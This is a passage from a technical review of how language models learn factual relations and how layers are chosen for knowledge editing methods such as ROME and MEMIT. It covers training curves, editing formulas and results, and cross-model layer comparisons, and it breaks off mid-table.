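More recent work does find that models learn some types of relation faster than others, at least during their original training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B on ten relations. The seven that they class as location-based first reached 80% accuracy at step 25,000, while the three whose answers are people's names (authors, chief executives and film directors) took until step 70,000. The right name was often among the top ten candidates before it ranked first. The researchers suggest that the training text contains more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more plausible answers to choose between when the answer is a name. The number of possible answers can also shift a relation's curve across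 layers.

Each relation has only 12 to 20 facts, and the location group also includes sports and official languages. Familiarity is another possible cause. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo models are more likely to recall facts that occur more often in their training text, and memorise many of these frequent facts early. A relation with mostly famous subjects would therefore seem to need fewer steps than one with obscure subjects, even if the relation itself made no difference.

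Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how much prior knowledge matters in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs of disease (ataxia is HP:0001251). Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted its identifier as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA in all layers for 20 epochs and recorded when it first gave each identifier correctly.

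The model's accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. Facts with latent knowledge took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn, and the others took 11.4. Within the first group, facts the model had sampled correctly at least 10% of the time took 1.0 epoch, and the rest took 3.4. All these facts have the same relation type, "has identifier", so the variation in learning time comes entirely from differences between facts.

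A spread this wide could easily make one relation seem to need more training than another. Suppose the model has latent knowledge of 80% of the facts in one relation and 20% of those in another. The first relation would take an average of 0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 11.4 = 4.6 epochs, and the second would take 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.8 × 11.4 = 9.7. A developer might conclude that the second relation needs about twice the tuning depth, although both contain the same two kinds of fact in different proportions. The proportions would also differ in another model, because latent knowledge depends on what a model learned in its original training.

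Invented facts avoid this problem, since no model can know them beforehand. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) mixed such facts into the training text of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper plots a curve for each language but not for each relation. If relations follow curves of this shape, the stopping point matters most on the steep part, and a developer who can train up to the plateau gains little from choosing a separate stopping point for each relation.

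Jang and colleagues found with invented capitals that a model can reach a plateau in one wording and still fail in another. They also trained a model on five relations together, with 200 invented facts in each. In the wording used for training, all five relations scored between 98% and 99.5%. When the request was a list entry ending in a colon, the score was 0.2% for capitals, 0.1% for organisations' founders and 34.4% for birth years. The researchers note that the model produces years more readily after a colon. When the model had first trained on other facts in five different forms, all five relations scored at least 97% on the same request. The gap between birth years and capitals therefore came from how easily the model could answer that form of request, and more epochs on the same sentences would have been the wrong remedy.

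Relations can also differ in how far training on some subjects helps with others. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion weights. They took a relation the model already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random animal, so that every place in Europe might get "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places, presenting the animals as emblems in a novel, and then asked it about places they had left out. A model that has learned the animals for Paris and Italy can give the right one for Munich only by using what it knows about continents.

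Every relation got 20 epochs of training with all weights free to change, and every model learned its training subjects perfectly, but accuracy on the subjects left out varied widely between relations. The best predictor of this accuracy was how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the model before fine-tuning, with a correlation across relations of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. How well the model could state the original facts correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for this recall, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in text.

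Relation types therefore respond differently to the same training recipe. But the difference appeared after every relation had reached 100% on its training subjects, so a rule that stops training when the facts are memorised would not have detected it. Mehri and Schütze did not vary the number of epochs or the tuning site, so their results do not show whether changing either would help a poorly readable relation.

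### Adding a whole knowledge base

The biomedical study included three models infused with knowledge from UMLS, the database its test queries came from. Each was trained with one recipe for all relation types.

SapBERT starts from PubMedBERT and learns synonyms. UMLS gives each concept a code and lists its names, and contrastive tuning pulls together the vectors of names with the same code, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". CODER also starts from PubMedBERT and uses synonyms, but adds training on relation triples. UmlsBERT starts from ClinicalBERT and continues blank-filling on hospital notes, with a changed target that also accepts words for the same UMLS concept as the hidden word. The right baseline for UmlsBERT is therefore ClinicalBERT, although its score looks like a failure of infusion next to PubMedBERT's. Meng and colleagues tested all of them on MedLAMA with Contrastive-Probe:

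| Model | acc@1, full set | acc@1, hard set | acc@10, full set | acc@10, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 5.71% | 4.49% | 24.31% | 21.74% |
| SapBERT | 7.80% | 5.15% | 30.41% | 26.09% |
| CODER | 8.00% | 6.08% | 26.41% | 22.69% |
| ClinicalBERT | 1.83% | 0.71% | 8.64% | 5.45% |
| UmlsBERT | 2.94% | 1.80% | 11.64% | 7.75% |

All three infused models beat their starting points, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from new facts. SapBERT trained on synonym pairs, which show which names belong together but not which drug treats which disease. Its gain probably comes from better vectors for names, and from training that resembles the tuning step in Contrastive-Probe. This fits the results, since its acc@1 advantage over PubMedBERT falls from 2.1 points on the full set to 0.7 on the hard set, where shared words help less. CODER keeps more of its advantage (1.6 of 2.3 points),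 but its training triples come from the same database as the test, so it may have trained on some of the answers.

Other methods divide the knowledge before adding it. *K-Adapter* (2020) keeps the original model fixed and trains a separate adapter for each kind of knowledge. Each adapter takes its input from several of the model's intermediate layers. The paper trains two adapters independently, one for factual knowledge and one for linguistic knowledge, so a new one can be added without changing the old ones. This division is much coarser than one by relation type.

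*Mixture-of-Partitions* (2021), by several of the researchers behind the biomedical study, splits a large biomedical knowledge graph into smaller sub-graphs and trains one adapter for each. The graph is made of triples, each linking a subject to an object by a relation, and the adapters learn to predict the object from the other two. A further layer then uses attention to combine the adapters' outputs, as *The Effectiveness of Masked Language Modeling and Adapters for Factual Knowledge Injection* (2022) explains. Such a layer could also let a system with one adapter per relation avoid picking a single adapter for each question.

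With SciBERT as the starting model, Mixture-of-Partitions improved four of six scores and lowered two. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 29.4% to 33.0%, while accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, fell from 57.4% to 54.8%, a drop within the variation between runs. These tests measure performance on whole tasks, not how well the model learned each relation. A sub-graph can also contain many relation types, and every adapter spans the same layers.

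Some newer methods do choose layers, though not by relation:

- *SR-KI* (2025) looks for a single layer at which to supply knowledge from an external database. It gives one layer at a time the correct entries and all other layers random wrong ones, then keeps the layer with the highest retrieval accuracy for all facts.
- *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) prompts Qwen2.5 7B to name up to ten of its own 28 layers for each new passage, and then attaches adapters to those layers. One passage may contain facts of several relation types.
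- *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer that responds most strongly to each piece of knowledge and changes it together with its two neighbours.

Choosing layers separately for each fact or passage could in principle capture differences between relations, if they exist. But *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), which is also about knowledge editing, like the last method, found that a fixed layer usually worked about as well as the best layer for each case.

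### What a fair test would hold constant

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare relation-specific layers or stopping points with one uniform recipe. Comparing uniform, relation-specific and randomly assigned settings would fill this gap, but equal training time alone would not make the comparison fair.

Invented subjects and objects would remove differences in prior knowledge and frequency, as in the experiments on Norvessa. Every relation should have the same number of facts, possible answers and phrasings, and its answers should be of similar length. If "may treat" had ten phrasings and "may prevent" had two, a difference in their best number of training steps could come from the phrasings. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models trained on repeated statements of a fact often gave only approximately correct answers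 when they had to apply it, and that varied examples led to more exact answers.

All candidate tuning sites need the same number of trainable weights, and one of them must be the whole stack, because in Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, training all layers taught facts far better than training any block at equal capacity. A scheme that chooses layers for each relation could beat training the same late block for every relation and still be much worse than training every layer. The number of examples should also be calibrated separately for each site.

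Because relations share weights, training on other relations can still damage a relation whose facts are left out of later batches. In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested a model on identifiers from the Gene Ontology. Of 43 identifiers that the model knew beforehand, it got 24 wrong at some point during the 20 epochs of training, and the risk was about ten times higher for those absent from the training data. A relation's score at its own stopping point may therefore be much better than its score at the end of the whole run, which is the score that matters to a user.

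A cleaner design would give each relation its own number of exposures but shuffle them across the entire run, so that all relations finish together. The relations would then also share the same learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights. Trainers usually lower this rate over time, so early and late steps are not equivalent. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model every 20,000 steps during its original training and found the largest share of newly learned facts in the final interval, when the learning rate was lowest. If training on one relation stopped halfway through such a schedule, that relation would miss this phase, and its lower score would not show that it needed more exposures.

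Choosing settings separately for each relation gives many more chances to benefit from luck than choosing one uniform recipe. Suppose four sites and five numbers of exposures make 20 settings, all with a true accuracy of 50%. With 100 validation questions per relation, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. The best of 20 independent measurements would then overstate the true accuracy by about 9 points. For a uniform recipe chosen on the pooled questions of 19 relations, the overstatement would be only about 2 points. Real settings share questions and have correlated errors, so the bias would be smaller, but only separate test questions can remove it.

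The final test should use new wording and report transfer, boundedness, the loss of older facts and the error on ordinary text. A single correct answer is too noisy a sign that the model has learned a fact to be used for measuring learning speed. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) counts a fact as learned at the start of the first run of ten consecutive epochs in which the model answers correctly.

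The number of relations limits what such a test can detect, however many questions each relation has. If relation-specific settings improved accuracy by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across relations, 19 relations would give a standard error of 5/√19, or 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval would then include zero. With 70 relations, as many as Mehri and Schütze used, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the interval would exclude zero.

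## Choosing a layer for knowledge editing

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, whereas knowledge editing makes a calculated change meant to give the model a new answer for a chosen fact without affecting its other answers. Most editing methods change a single layer or a few neighbouring ones, so an editor has to choose which layers to change. If relation types had different best layers, knowing those layers should be most useful for knowledge editing.

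### How ROME changes one matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues published ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022, in the same paper as causal tracing. ROME changes one matrix, W, in the MLP of one layer. W shrinks the expanded vector back to its original length. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the expanded vector is the key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value. The layer adds this value to the residual stream.

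Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden, a false fact that Hase and colleagues use as an example. The program runs the model on the university's name after several openings and averages the expanded vectors at the name's last token to get the key. To find the new value, v*, the program adjusts the MLP output at that token by gradient descent until the model gives "Sweden" a high probability. A penalty discourages values that also change how the model continues a neutral prompt about the university.

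The remaining step is to change W so that this key produces the new value while other keys produce nearly the same values as before. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write this as a minimisation problem. (This is not the Liu who led the study of relation-specific neurons.) Let the columns of K₀ be the keys for knowledge the model should keep. The program looks for the change Δ that

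minimises ‖ΔK₀‖², subject to (W + Δ)k = v*

and the solution is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v* − Wk and C = K₀K₀ᵀ

Here r is the required change in the output, and C records which directions the existing keys use most. Δ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. In GPT-J, an edit changes nearly all of W's roughly 67 million entries, but two vectors with about 20,000 numbers in total determine the whole change.

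A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Writing matrices row by row, let W = [2, 0; 0, 1] and k = (1, 1), so the current value is Wk = (2, 1). The editor wants v* = (0, 3), which makes r = (−2, 2). Suppose most existing keys lie along the first axis, with C = [4, 0; 0, 1]. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, so the row vector is (0.2, 0.8), and

Δ = [−0.4, −1.6; 0.4, 1.6]

W + Δ = [1.6, −1.6; 0.4, 2.6]

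The new matrix maps (1, 1) to (0, 3), as intended. It also changes the output for other keys. The output for (1, 0) moves from (2, 0) to (1.6, 0.4), and the output for (0, 1) moves from (0, 1) to (−1.6, 2.6), four times as far. If the formula ignored C, both outputs would move by the same amount. Including C shifts most of the side effects to the direction in which few existing keys lie.

### How MEMIT spreads the change

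MEMIT, a later method from the same group, can insert thousands of facts at once. It drops the requirement that every new key produce exactly its new value, and looks for a compromise between new and old knowledge. For a single fact, the update is

Δ = λ₁ r kᵀ (λ₁kkᵀ + λ₂C)⁻¹

where λ₁ is the weight on the new fact and λ₂ the weight on existing knowledge. With both weights at 1, this update would move the output in the example 56% of the way from (2, 1) to (0, 3). Raising λ₁ to 10 would move it 93% of the way. As λ₁ grows further, the update approaches ROME's.

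MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. When editing layers 4 to 8, it first computes the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits layer 4 to close one-fifth of the gap between the current vector and that target. It measures the gap again before each later edit, closing a quarter of what remains at layer 5, a third at layer 6, half at layer 7 and the rest at layer 8. If every edit closed exactly its share, each layer would contribute a fifth of the total change, and no single matrix would have to change much.

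In their 2026 experiments, Liu and colleagues still edit the same block of layers, 4 to 8, in both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B for every fact, whatever its relation.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

Choosing an edit layer by measuring where a fact is located assumes that an edit works best at that layer. For example, if measurements located "capital of" facts in layer 5 and "may treat" facts in layer 9, capitals would be edited at layer 5 and treatments at layer 9. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on the 652 GPT-J facts they had traced, using ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time.

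Their main measure of success is the rewrite score, the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit's score is the share of the possible increase in probability that it achieves, so raising "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 99%. Edits at layer 6 tended to score very slightly lower on facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should score higher where tracing effects are stronger.

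The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores (R²), while the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing once the layer was known.

The choice of layer is less delicate than these percentages suggest. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at layer 28. Near-perfect scores also leave little variation for tracing to predict. The paraphrase score, which applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt, leaves more. For that score, layer choice explained 27.9% of the variation, tracing 0.1%, and the two together 30.3%. The 2.4 points that tracing adds to layer choice are statistically significant but would be little help in choosing a layer.

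Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing fails as a guide because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit affects part of them. They picked out 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, adding the tracing effect raised the explained share from 92.7% to 92.9%, so the result hardly changed. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a method that locates information by setting MLP outputs to zero.

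Hase and colleagues did not group their facts by relation. A tracing curve averaged over a relation's facts would be less noisy than the curve for a single fact, and might predict editing success somewhat better. They also did not test whether the best layer for a probe is also a good layer to edit.

### How one layer can override another

An edit at layer 6 can change a fact that tracing locates at layer 16, partly because layers add their outputs to a running sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 14 to 18 together add 5 units in favour of "Spain". An edit at layer 6 that adds 12 units in favour of "Sweden" can outweigh them without changing anything in those layers. ROME's search for a new value makes this likely because it scores each candidate by the model's final answer, which reflects whatever the later layers do, including any change in their behaviour that the edit causes.

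Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the later evidence that a model can retrieve a fact by more than one path. They did not test the hypothesis, and they point out a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where information enters the stack.

ROME edits fail at the last layer, probably because no attention follows that layer's MLP. ROME changes what an MLP adds at the subject's last token, and attention in a later layer has to carry that information to the end of the prompt.

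Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one version, the edit had to erase the correct answer, which should depend on where the fact is stored. Tracing added at most 0.3 points to the explained variation in rewrite scores. In another version, the edit had to strengthen the correct answer, and tracing added at most 1.1 points.

The tracing effect helped predict edit success most in a task called Fact Forcing. This task adds noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, and the edit has to make the model give the correct answer anyway. The tracing effect added 2.7 points when the researchers fine-tuned one layer, 3.2 points when they fine-tuned five, and less than one point when they used ROME or MEMIT. Even in this task, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since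 nobody needs to edit a model to answer questions about a subject obscured by noise.

### One layer for every fact

GPT-J dates from 2021, and a different way of locating facts might work better than tracing. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* uses editing success instead of tracing to find the best layer. The researchers edited each fact at every layer in turn and kept the layer that worked best for that fact. They compared these layers with a "golden layer", the single layer with the best average over the whole dataset. They edited with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and measured rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly.

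| Dataset | GPT-2 XL, best per fact | GPT-2 XL, one layer | Llama 2 7B, best per fact | Llama 2 7B, one layer | Gemma 3 12B, best per fact | Gemma 3 12B, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| WikiBio | 89.0% | 82.6% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 93.0% | 85.4% |
| WikiRecent | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| CounterFact | 100.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% | >99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

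On a fifth dataset, WikiCounterfact, the single layer reached 95.4% in GPT-2 XL, 99.2% in Llama 2 and 94.2% in Gemma 3. The paper's table shows no significant difference in six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset (only five are given in the text, which omits Llama 2 on CounterFact). Most of the other gaps are small. The clear exceptions are on WikiBio, where the gap is 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 points in Gemma 3.

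The comparison gives per-fact layer selection an advantage, because the researchers chose each fact's layer after seeing the results. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so each fact's score is the best of 48 attempts. Chance alone can raise such a score, as it could when Wallat and colleagues pooled 12 readouts of BERT. The effect of chance is probably larger on WikiBio than on the other datasets, because WikiBio edits insert whole statements about a person. A long statement can be partly right in many ways, whereas a one-word answer is usually right or wrong.

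This bias makes the results more informative about relation types, although the paper does not break them down by relation type. Choosing a layer for each relation is more flexible than using one layer for everything but less flexible than choosing a layer for each fact, so its rewrite accuracy on the same facts must fall between the two columns for each model. For Llama 2, relation-specific layers could not have gained more than about one point over a single layer on any dataset in the table. For GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3, the limit is 2.3 points on datasets other than WikiBio. These limits apply only to this editing method and this score, and relation-specific layers might still help with reworded questions.

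The researchers also checked whether a layer chosen on some facts works on others. They used about 10% of each dataset to choose the layer and tested it on the rest. The chosen layer usually scored less than one point below the best layer. But for Gemma 3 on ZsRE, they chose layer 27, which scored 93.3%, when layer 18 would have scored 97.6%. Choosing the wrong shared layer can therefore lower the score more than the decision to share a layer does.

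Choosing the layer on a different dataset lowered the score by 1.8 points on average. WikiBio in Gemma 3 was again an exception, with 70.5% at the layer chosen on ZsRE and 85.2% at the layer chosen on WikiBio's own sample. The datasets differ in the length and form of the new answers as well as in their relations, so the relations may not explain the drop.

### The best layer depends on the measure

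Rewrite accuracy covers only the exact prompt used for the edit. *Golden Layers* also measures rephrase accuracy (success on a rewording), locality (the share of unrelated answers that stay the same) and portability (success on questions that follow from the new fact). On ZsRE alone, these measures favour very different layers, counting from 0:

| Measure | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) |
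|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite accuracy | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Rephrase accuracy | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Locality | 47 | 3 | 11 |
| Portability | 29 | 12 | 22 |
| All measures combined | 16 | 7 | 19 |

In GPT-2 XL, the best layer for locality is the last one, presumably because an edit there has almost no effect. In Gemma 3, the best layers for locality and rephrasing are 29 layers apart. A study that reports different best editing layers for two relations needs to show that the difference holds across measures, or at least on the measure that matters to the user.

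The same trade-off affects methods that try to find a good layer without testing them all. The paper's own method, Layer Gradient Analysis, uses gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a given answer. For a sample of facts, it computes one gradient for the old answer and one for the new in each layer. It multiplies these gradients entry by entry, adds up the products, and picks the layer with the highest total. In GPT-2 XL, this was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. For Gemma 3 on ZsRE, the layer it picked had 95.4% rewrite accuracy, compared with 85.8% for the layer chosen by causal tracing. But locality fell from 94.2% to 77.4%, so the edit changed many more unrelated answers.

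### Choosing a layer for each input

Some researchers still think the editing layer should vary because items of knowledge differ. MOSE, the method in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, computes how far each layer's current output is from the desired one, relative to the size of the layer's weights and the strength of its response to the input. It picks the layer where this figure is lowest.

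The researchers ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, with three set-ups on Llama 3 8B. Editing the preset layer that ROME uses did worst, editing a single layer chosen by MOSE's rule did better, and editing the chosen layer and its two neighbours did best. This is evidence against ROME's default layer, but another fixed layer might do better than the default, and *Golden Layers* found that fixed choices can differ a lot. The third set-up also edits three layers instead of one, which may explain some of its advantage. To isolate the value of choosing a layer by input, the ablation would have needed to test the best fixed layer, alone and with its neighbours.

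MOSE's 12.08% gain over earlier methods comes from the whole method, so it does not by itself show which layer is best to edit. MOSE multiplies the weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix, whereas other editors add a matrix to W. The multiplication rotates or reflects the outputs without changing the overall size of the weights. According to the paper, this keeps the model stable over thousands of edits.

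Gu, Zeng and colleagues tested a similar idea on models that process images as well as text. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), they use a measure that needs only one run of the model per edit. At each layer, they apply the model's output component to the last token's vector just before and just after the MLP, and compare the probabilities of the desired answer:

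contribution = log P after the MLP − log P before the MLP

If an MLP raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.06, its contribution is log 3, or about 1.1. The method edits the layers in the upper half of the stack with the highest contributions. Causal tracing is far slower in such models, taking about 9.5 minutes per item.

Because the calculation uses the new answer, it finds layers that already push the model towards the answer the editor wants, rather than locating the old fact. Those layers may be a sensible place to edit, but this result does not support the idea that facts should be edited where the model stores them.

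The researchers compared three ways of choosing layers. The second column gives accuracy on rewordings of the edited question, and the third on other questions about the same image whose answers depend on the edit.

| Layers edited | Rewordings | Related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last three layers | 93.1% | 70.9% |
| Layers chosen by causal tracing | 93.3% | 75.0% |
| Layers chosen for each input | 91.1% | 76.3% |

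On related questions, choosing layers by input scored 5.4 points higher than using the last three layers, but causal tracing had already gained 4.1 of those points. Choosing by input added the remaining 1.2 but lost 2.2 on rewordings, and the paper gives no margin of error for either figure. It is also unclear which model the comparison used, because the caption names Gemma 3 but the first row repeats the figures given elsewhere in the paper for InternVL3.5. The method is unsuitable for repeated use at present, as most of its scores fell to nearly zero after ten edits in a row. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the network that generates the weight changes, which they trained on the unedited model.

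Commonsense knowledge is a more promising case for varying the layer. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), Gupta, Mondal and colleagues edited GPT-2 models' judgements about whether everyday statements are plausible. Unmodified MEMIT performed poorly, and they improved it by changing how they selected layers and which tokens they edited. Judging a statement is a different task from completing one, though, so the task may explain the need for new settings as much as the kind of knowledge does.

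### What an editor should do

For now, an editor should choose one layer, or one block of neighbouring layers, for each model and use it for every relation. To choose it, the editor should test candidates on a sample of the facts to be edited, using reworded and unrelated questions as well as the original prompts. The default layers in ROME or MEMIT are a reasonable starting point, but *Golden Layers* shows that another fixed layer can do much better.

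Finding a separate layer for each relation by trial would also take a long time. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* reports that one ROME edit takes about 12 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, trying 100 facts at each of 32 layers would take almost 11 hours. Repeating this for 19 relations, as many as in the biomedical collection MedLAMA, would take more than eight days. And with 100 facts, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 2.2 points, about as large as the biggest possible gain outside WikiBio. An editor who tries this should keep the relation-specific layers only if they beat the best shared layer on facts not used to choose the layers.

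Edits at different depths can also interfere. Suppose an editor changes a "may treat" fact at layer 9 and later changes a "capital of" fact at layer 5. The second edit can alter the vectors that reach layer 9, so the keys there may no longer match those used for the first edit. Liu and colleagues encounter this problem with methods that edit several layers. They prove that making edits one at a time with their method gives the same result as making them all together, but the proof does not cover edits to one layer that change the keys in a later one.

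Someone with thousands of facts to change should worry more about how the edits accumulate than about the layer. Liu and colleagues kept the layers fixed and compared ways of combining 10,000 edits. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and its successor AlphaEdit had both failed by about 2,000 edits when the edits came one at a time, while making all the edits together still worked at 10,000. (*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing* reports 90% success for AlphaEdit after 4,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

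After all 10,000 CounterFact edits with Liu and colleagues' own method, Qwen3 8B still gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited prompts, and its general knowledge had hardly declined. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0% of rewordings, and its locality score was 8.8%, down from an already low 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits. A model can therefore have a high success rate on edited prompts despite extensive damage to its other answers, so an editor should check those answers throughout a long series of edits.

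## Comparing layers across models

Testing every layer of a model takes hours, so people editing models would save time if a layer that works in one model also worked in others. Consistency across models would also strengthen the claim about relation types, because finding the same best layer for "capital of" in many models would be evidence about the relation and not just about one model's training.

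### Why layer 10 has no fixed meaning

Layer 10 is in the upper half of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, but a quarter of the way up Qwen3 14B, which has 40. In BERT-base it is the third from last. The models' vectors differ in length, and since each model learned its own directions, the fifth number in one model's vector has no counterpart in another's. Some researchers number the first layer 0 and others number it 1.

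The training objective also matters. Unlike a decoder's vectors, BERT's also draw on later words, so vectors from the same depth may hold different information even for the same sentence.

Tokenizers can change how early a fact becomes recoverable. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer decoder on about 184,000 sentences about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. With one token per word, linear probes recovered 71% of the answers from the starting vectors, before the layer processed them. In a similar experiment with one token per name, the probes recovered over 97%. A model that splits names into many pieces probably needs some of its early layers to combine them.

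### Onset layers as a test of relative depth

Relative depth corrects for the number of layers. Agarwal's patching experiments used the same prompt families in four decoders, so we can check how much this correction helps. The table shows the depth at which the relation and the entity each began to control the answer at the last token, using the 40% threshold.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Relative depth | Entity onset | Relative depth |
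|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 21% | 18 | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 31% | 20 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 44% | 32 | 89% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 44% | 24 | 75% |

The relation onset comes before the entity onset in all four models, but the layers at which they occur vary widely. Dividing by the number of layers reduces this variation only a little. The highest relation onset is 2.7 times the lowest in layer numbers and 2.1 times the lowest in relative depth. For the entity onset, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.4. Relative depth cannot explain why Llama 3 8B and Phi-2 differ by four layers in each onset, because both models have 32 layers.

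The relative depth of entity onset in Llama 3 8B would predict an onset at layer 17.5 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is almost exactly right. It would predict layer 22.5 in Qwen2.5 3B, which is more than nine layers too early.

Some of the variation in relation onset comes from the choice of threshold. In Llama 3 8B, the onset moves from layer 4 at a threshold of 20% to layer 14 at 50%. In Llama 3.2 3B, it stays at layer 6 up to a threshold of 40% and then jumps to layer 14, probably because the success rate is just below 50% for several layers. At the 50% threshold, all four relation onsets lie between 44% and 61% of the model's depth, and Llama 3 8B replaces Llama 3.2 3B as the model with the earliest onset. The entity onsets move by two layers at most, so the late entity onset in Qwen2.5 3B is a much more reliable difference between models.

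Agarwal found the same order with steering, which adds a vector representing a change of relation or entity to the model's internal state. In the middle layers, relation vectors had the intended effect in 62–77% of trials and entity vectors in 1–25%. Entity vectors worked better in the late layers of every model, with a rate of only 43% in Qwen2.5 3B but 86–95% in the others. Agarwal therefore claims only that the order is general and warns against treating the layer numbers as universal.

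### The same relations in three models

Agarwal's onsets are averages over several relations. Ravfogel and colleagues studied relation types individually, training linear probes in three models to recover the object from the subject's vectors. They took the relations from T-REx, which Wallat and colleagues also used for BERT. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best layer and that layer's number.

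| Relation | Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 14B (40 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages spoken | 85%, layer 12 | 86%, layer 16 | 85%, layer 30 |
| Country | 60%, layer 12 | 62%, layer 24 | 57%, layer 30 |
| Citizenship | 55%, layer 12 | 57%, layer 24 | 54%, layer 20 |

"Country" is best at a relative depth of 75% in all three models. This is only weak evidence that the models agree, because the two larger models each have just one exception to 75% among these relations, so at least one relation was bound to match. The exceptions also differ, since "languages spoken" peaks early in Llama 3.1 8B and citizenship peaks early in Qwen3 14B.

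The best layer for genre also differs between the two Llama models. It is layer 12 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B and layer 8 of 32 in the larger model. For place of birth, the best layer is at 75% of the depth in both. All five relations have the same best layer in Llama 3.2 1B, so a developer using that model would have no reason to choose different layers for different relations.

All of these best layers lie at a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the depth, which suggests that the probes covered only a few evenly spaced layers. The real peaks could be closer together or further apart. "Languages spoken" is the easiest of the three relations in every model and citizenship the hardest, and no relation's score varies by more than five points across models. How easily a probe can read a relation therefore seems more consistent across models than the layer where it reads the relation best.

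Ravfogel and colleagues also tested five models on a larger set of 42 relations and averaged the results by type of subject. For facts about people, the best layer was 36 in Qwen3 14B and 12 in Phi-4. Both models have 40 layers, and both probes reached about 66% accuracy. If accuracy is nearly the same across many of the layers, as the equal scores suggest, a tiny difference can decide which layer scores best.

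The best layer for facts about buildings was the last one in all five models, while the best layer for facts about programming languages was between 25% and 50% of the depth in four of them. So the kind of fact may affect which layer is best, and do so similarly across models. But each category contains several relations, and its items have their own kind of name, and either could produce the pattern.

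Even the ranking of relations by score can change with a model's training. When Meng and colleagues compared biomedical models on MedLAMA, BlueBERT did best on "disease has normal tissue origin" and PubMedBERT on "gene product encoded by gene". They guessed that the difference came from the text each model was trained on. That is reasonable, but the models' tokenizers also differ, and the fixed number of tuning steps may have favoured different relations in different models.

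### Training the same layers in five model families

Ramnauth and Scassellati built relative depth into their design. They repeated their LoRA experiments in five models from different families, training an early, middle or late quarter of each model's layers. For invented facts, late layers gave better transfer than early ones every time:

| Model | Facts: late minus early, transfer | New words: early minus late, acquisition |
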